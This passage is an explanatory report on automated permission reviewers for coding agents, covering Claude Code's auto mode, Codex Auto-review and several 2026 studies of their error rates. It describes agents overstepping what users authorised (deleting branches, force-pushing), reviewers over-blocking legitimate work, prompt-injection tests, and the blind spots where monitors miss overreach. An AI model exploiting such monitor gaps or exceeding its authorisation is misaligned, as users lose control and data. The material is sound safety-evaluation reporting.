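A filter still leaves some decisions to the user, but an automated reviewer normally makes all of them, and the user sees permission prompts only in special cases. The best-documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026.

### How auto mode handles a tool call

Many tool calls never reach the automated reviewer. Claude Code first applies the user's standing rules, but it suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. It then allows actions that only read data and edits to files in the project folder, since the user can inspect those edits later through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the reviewer.

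The review has two stages. In the first, a model instructed to block when in doubt gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the model examines the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides.

In Anthropic's launch tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of legitimate actions and missed 6.6% of overreach. With both stages, the system blocked 0.4% of legitimate actions and missed 17% of overreach. Out of 1,000 legitimate actions, the first stage would flag 85 and the second would then approve 81 of them. Out of 100 cases of overreach, the first would flag about 93 and the second would then approve about 10 of them. By the earlier formulas, the second stage raises $d'$ from about 2.9 to 3.6 and the criterion $c$ from about −0.1 to 0.8, so the complete system is better at telling legitimate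 actions from overreach and also more inclined to approve actions.

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. This prevents the agent from talking the reviewer into a bad decision and keeps hostile text on a web page from reaching the reviewer. Anthropic found that adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without them, the reviewer can't check where a detail came from. In the branch example, it would see fourteen names and the request to "clean up old branches", but not the list the agent chose them from. Anthropic says the reviewer would block the deletion because the request was too vague to cover it.

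When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer way to continue. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes*, the user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, permission prompts return and continue until the user approves an action.

Users can also keep some decisions for themselves. An "ask" rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, and the reviewer treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block that action. These instructions can get lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a standing rule for anything that must never happen.

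### Error rates at launch and since

The false-block rate of 0.4% comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, and the miss rate of 17% comes from 52 real cases of overreach. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

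In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes). The reviewer accepted this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the saved history on the server. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the reviewer's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

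Anthropic's August article gives no new result for the 52 actions. Its newer figures come from other tests, including the experiment with 1,053 testers, in which auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, also tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate across these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. The attacks were deliberately harder than those in normal use, so 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in normal use.

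Anthropic commissioned a third test from another company, Trajectory Labs. It covered prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when Claude models ran without auto mode's checks, so nearly all of this result comes from the models' own resistance. An automated reviewer made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the attacks' success rate from 19% to 5.8%. OpenAI had released a newer version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published these figures.

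### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex relies more heavily on isolation. The agent works in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files it can change and normally blocks the internet. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it, in place of the user.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates auto-review with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have stopped for the user's approval in manual mode. Auto-review approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found another way forward after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. The paper reports that, in general, sessions with auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less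 often than in manual mode.

Codex's reviewer has more information than Claude Code's. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Auto-review*, the reviewer sees the results of earlier tool calls and the agent's messages to the user, and can look up missing facts without changing anything. After a denial, the agent must not seek the same outcome another way. Codex stops the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. The user can override a denial for one exact action, but the reviewer checks that action again and can still refuse it.

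Auto-review blocked 0.9% of a sample of real requests that users had approved, and missed 9.7% of artificial cases of overreach. Since users often approve requests without reading them, some of those blocks may have been correct. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review doesn't guarantee security, and that it can't catch harm inside the sandbox because it doesn't review actions there.

### Fewer interruptions

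Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, according to *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's blog (Vorwerck, 2026). If all the interruptions were permission prompts, someone who used to answer 60 would now answer about 7. At 18 seconds each, the time spent answering them would fall from 18 minutes to about 2.

Some users use the time they save to run more agents. One engineer in the article usually has three or four sessions open at once. Four sessions would produce about 27 prompts, or 8 minutes of interruptions. That is still less than half the original interruption time, for four times as much agent work.

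Auto mode may also give people more code to review. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, though these users chose auto mode and may already have been more productive. If auto mode did cause the increase, somebody has to review five pull requests for every four before. In the survey of 203 developers, more people found checking unfamiliar code highly demanding than found handling approval requests and other interruptions highly demanding. Auto mode therefore removes one of the less demanding parts of supervision but may add to one of the most demanding. Neither company reports a direct measure of mental effort, such as the NASA-TLX.

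### The comparison of flagged sessions

In real use, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode than with manual approval, at least among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Anthropic examined such sessions from May and June 2026, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model rated how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A rating of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level.

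These figures can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was opt-in at the time, and Anthropic had advised users not to rely on it for high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed this advice would have done their most dangerous work with manual approval. That alone could produce more serious harm in manual sessions, even if manual review were just as effective as auto mode.

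The way Anthropic selected the sessions is another problem. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, serious harm occurred in 24 of each, and the safety systems flagged all 48 of these. If false alarms brought the total flagged to 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, serious harm would appear in 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the flagged manual ones, although both modes were equally safe. Session length could bias the result in the opposite direction, because a longer auto mode session gives the agent more chances to do harm.

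Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it compared, so the statistical uncertainty is also unknown. To measure the effect of auto mode, it could have given the new default to a random group of users first, then compared harm between them and the remaining users across all sessions.

Instead, Anthropic changed the default for whole groups of customers. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on August 14 that auto mode had become the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. Anthropic at first left it optional for large organisations and people who used Claude through cloud providers. By late November, Anthropic listed it as the default for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan and provider, with exceptions such as organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps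 for individual and team subscribers. Users who had already chosen another mode in Claude Code could keep it.

### An independent test with ambiguous requests

Auto mode did much worse in its first independent evaluation. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for jobs such as cancelling computing tasks or cleaning up branches. Each request had a clear goal but left out which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. In carrying out the requests, the agent took 253 actions that changed something.

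Auto mode allowed 81% of the harmful actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits to files in the project, which skip the reviewer by design. But even among the 160 actions it checked, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. It blocked harmful and legitimate actions about equally often, so its $d'$ was close to zero, compared with about 3.6 in Anthropic's launch data.

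Ji and colleagues consider the two results compatible because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their figures come from a stress test, so they don't measure how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. The figures do show that auto mode's success at launch doesn't carry over to requests with unclear limits.

### Telling the reviewer what the user authorised

A later experiment suggests that the reviewers mostly lacked information about what the user wanted. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the AmPermBench tasks on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code, a similar agent from Alibaba. The automated reviewers missed 54% of overreach in Claude Code, 93% in Codex and 80% in Qwen Code.

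Of the 143 actions that counted as overreach, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, one task was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but this limit wasn't in the request. A more capable model can't reliably guess such a limit, and stronger models from the same companies missed slightly more overreach in Codex and Qwen Code. In Claude Code, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and the software counts a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

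Yang and colleagues then added a short statement of scope to each request. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development area that belonged to a named person and project. They submitted the same actions to the reviewers again.

| Product | Overreach missed, original request | Overreach missed, scope stated | Legitimate blocked, original request | Legitimate blocked, scope stated |
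|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, so the improvement did not come from greater caution. For Claude Code, the figures imply that $d'$ rose from about zero to about 3.5, close to its level at launch. The rates are imprecise because Claude Code's agent produced only 24 cases of overreach. Its reviewer was also inconsistent. On three occasions with identical requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of these actions.

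The statements helped the agents even more than the reviewers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the scope stated, none of them attempted any overreach. The share of tasks that ended exactly as the answer key required rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code. (For Qwen Code it rose only to 49%, partly because the agent kept attempting another action that the reviewer denied.)

A person who reviews their own agent's actions may know the missing rule without having written it down. A user who sees a colleague's name on a file can refuse to let the agent delete it, while an automated reviewer with only the original request has no basis for refusing. The experiment with 1,053 testers couldn't measure this advantage of manual prompts, because nobody needed private knowledge to see that its commands were dangerous.

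The user could provide the same knowledge once, at the start. Typing "Delete only my local branches" takes a few seconds and would rule out the deletion on the server. But Yang and colleagues wrote their statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct. Real users will forget some limits, and the experiment didn't measure how much effort it takes to write the statements or what effect incomplete ones have.

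In a separate comparison across nine models, the results of earlier tool calls helped only when the scope was also stated. Stating the scope reduced the average miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the results reduced it to 2%. For example, a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so a reviewer that knows the user wants to cancel only their own jobs still has to look up who owns that job. Claude Code's reviewer normally can't see tool results, because Anthropic withholds them to protect the reviewer from hostile text.

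### Showing the reviewer what a command does

Stating the scope doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. `make clean` usually deletes files that the computer can rebuild, but a project can define it to delete the original source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the working environment, then runs the command in the original without internet access. It gives a model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read and the connections it attempted. Caper keeps the changes if the model approves and restores the saved copy otherwise.

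The researchers compared Caper with auto mode and other systems on two benchmarks. The first, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do a job causes harm. The second has 102 tasks in which the agent is asked to run a project tool that also destroys files, and another 102 that are identical except that the tool is harmless.

| System | Tasks with harm, SABER | Tasks with harm, destructive tools | Harmless tools blocked |
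|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper without the report of effects | – | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report, Caper's model could prevent much of the harm, but only by blocking most of the harmless tools too. With the report, it blocked just one of the 102 harmless tools. When the model instead predicted the effects from the command and its files, harm fell to 3.9% of tasks, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tools.

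The auto mode figures don't describe the product as most people use it, because the researchers kept the comparison fair by using an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both systems and a Chinese model as the agent. When they replaced the reviewer inside Claude Code with Caper and kept everything else the same, the share of destructive-tool tasks that ended in harm dropped from 62.7% to 6.9%. On SABER, the share dropped less, from 14.8% to 10.0%. This is good evidence that the report of effects caused the drop.

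An independent reviewer also did better than the agent that issued the command. YoloFS, the system described earlier, shows the agent which files changed and lets it undo the changes. On the destructive tools, 35.3% of the 102 runs with YoloFS ended in harm. The agent undid nothing in 36 of those runs, and 33 of the 36 ended in harm.

Caper adds no work for the user. Its median decision takes 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and running the command this way adds another half second when the model approves. But it covers only shell commands, and it can't test a command's effects on other computers. In the example of the fourteen branches, it could report that the command had tried to contact the server, but not whose work would disappear. The benchmarks also didn't include attackers who had adapted to the system.

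### Checking results and interrupting

When an automated reviewer decides permissions, the user's main chance to find mistakes is after the work is done. One engineer told Vorwerck that an agent had worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. Reviewing pull requests is easier to fit into a day than answering prompts all night. This later review works for code changes that nobody has put into use yet, but it comes too late to prevent a leaked password or a message to a customer.

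A user can also watch the agent and interrupt it. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of an Anthropic report from February, found that new Claude Code users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also approved all actions automatically in a larger share of sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action in advance to stepping in when something needs attention.

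The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a less favourable reading, stressing that experienced users give the agent much more freedom but don't interrupt it much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. They may also attempt harder tasks, which would give them more reasons to interrupt. The data don't show how many interruptions prevented harm, since people also interrupt to add a detail or correct a misunderstanding.

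Interrupting works best against problems that develop slowly, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program. Deleting fourteen branches can take only a second, so the command has probably finished by the time the user reads it.

### Whether users lose the ability to judge

People may also get worse at supervising as they delegate more. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, but the operator still has to take over in rare and difficult cases. Someone who rarely writes code or runs commands may gradually lose the knowledge needed to recognise when either is bad, and beginners may never acquire it.

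They also describe how poor supervision could make agents harder to supervise. Companies can use people's approvals to train agents. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident, simplified plans, which would discourage scrutiny further.

This position paper has little evidence about agents so far. Much of its evidence comes from other uses of automation and AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That result doesn't show whether programmers become worse at judging commands. The paper also cites interviews and personal accounts in which developers describe losing familiarity with the code they have to review. A direct test would follow programmers for months and measure how well they detect harmful actions without help.

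Mitchell and colleagues propose several countermeasures. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions in context. Employers could plant known errors in an agent's output and give a break or training to reviewers who miss them. People could regularly do their usual work without AI to maintain their skills. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to evaluate performance.

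They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts, and its user has to follow a plan as it unfolds. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because users need attention and judgement to use them.

Another reply is that users did little careful review to begin with. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and many users had already turned prompts off. Willison likewise argues that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Approving prompts by reflex probably gives users little practice at judging actions. If users' skills do fade, the more likely cause is that the agent does the programming, which happens with or without permission prompts.

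This reply is convincing only for inattentive users. At launch, Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. At a miss rate of 17%, auto mode catches 83% of overreach, so a person who catches more than that does better alone, provided they can keep it up through a long session.

Few people could do so for every action, but they might for a small number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that people decide at set points, chosen based on an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and that developers relax these requirements only as an agent proves reliable. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves.

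Some users Vorwerck interviewed already divide their work this way. An engineer at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when working on production systems and checks each tool call by hand. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The "ask" rule suggested earlier would similarly leave decisions about deleting branches on the shared server to the user, and the automated reviewer would handle most other actions.
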